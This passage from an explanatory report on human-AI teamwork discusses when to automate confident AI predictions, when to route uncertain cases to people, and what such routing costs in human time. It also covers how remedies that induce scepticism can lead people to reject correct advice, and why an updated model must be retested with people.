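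In their fact-checking experiment, people gave the AI's predictions too little weight, and they made less effort when the AI was confident. The best policy was to automate the cases where the AI was confident and give the uncertain ones to people, along with the AI's prediction. Automation brought most of the benefit, and showing people the prediction added almost nothing. The study of radiologists described earlier reached a similar conclusion.

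Automating the easy questions could also make it simpler for people to decide how much to trust the AI. If the AI in the worked example handled all the easy questions alone, the person would see only hard ones, on which the AI is right half the time, and would need only one level of trust. But the system would have to identify the hard questions itself. If it sent too many easy questions to people, it would do worse than always following the AI, as with a person who sorts questions imperfectly.

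Giving the uncertain cases to people can also take a lot of their time. In Xu and colleagues' study, individuals shown the AI's two most likely answers were about half a percentage point more accurate than the AI on low-confidence items. Unaided participants averaged about three minutes per question. At that rate, each additional right answer would take about nine hours. The same calculation for the court assistant gives about an hour of a law student's time for each additional right finding over automating the decision. Both estimates are very uncertain because the gains in accuracy are so small. Courts may also want a person to make the decision for reasons other than accuracy.

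### Effort, delay and changing limits

Assistance saved time in the court study, but other remedies take more time. In Srinivasan and Thomason's experiments, supporting explanations came with a 15-second wait, which would add 25 minutes to 100 questions if they appeared every time. Wolczynski and colleagues point to a similar problem in medicine, where having two radiologists read each scan improves accuracy but has not spread widely in the United States because of concerns about cost.

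Remedies that make people more sceptical can also lead them to reject good advice. If people in the face-matching task rejected an extra 1% of right advice, they would need to reject an extra 12% of wrong advice to make up for it, because the AI was right about 12 times as often as it was wrong. If an adviser is right only half the time on hard questions, rejecting an extra 1% of wrong advice is enough. Delays and reasons for doubt are therefore more likely to help if they appear only on questions that are hard for the AI. An organisation may accept that people will reject more good advice where missing a wrong answer is much more serious than rejecting a right one, as it might be at a border.

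An update to the AI can make these remedies out of date, just as it can with what people learn from experience. Users then need retraining. Routing rules are easier to revise, because developers can run the new model on old test questions and compare its answers with those people gave without help. The unaided answers remain useful as long as the people and the questions are similar. But developers can't reuse measurements of how people performed with the old model's advice, because people may respond differently to the new model's answers. They have to test the new version with people to find out whether it still helps.
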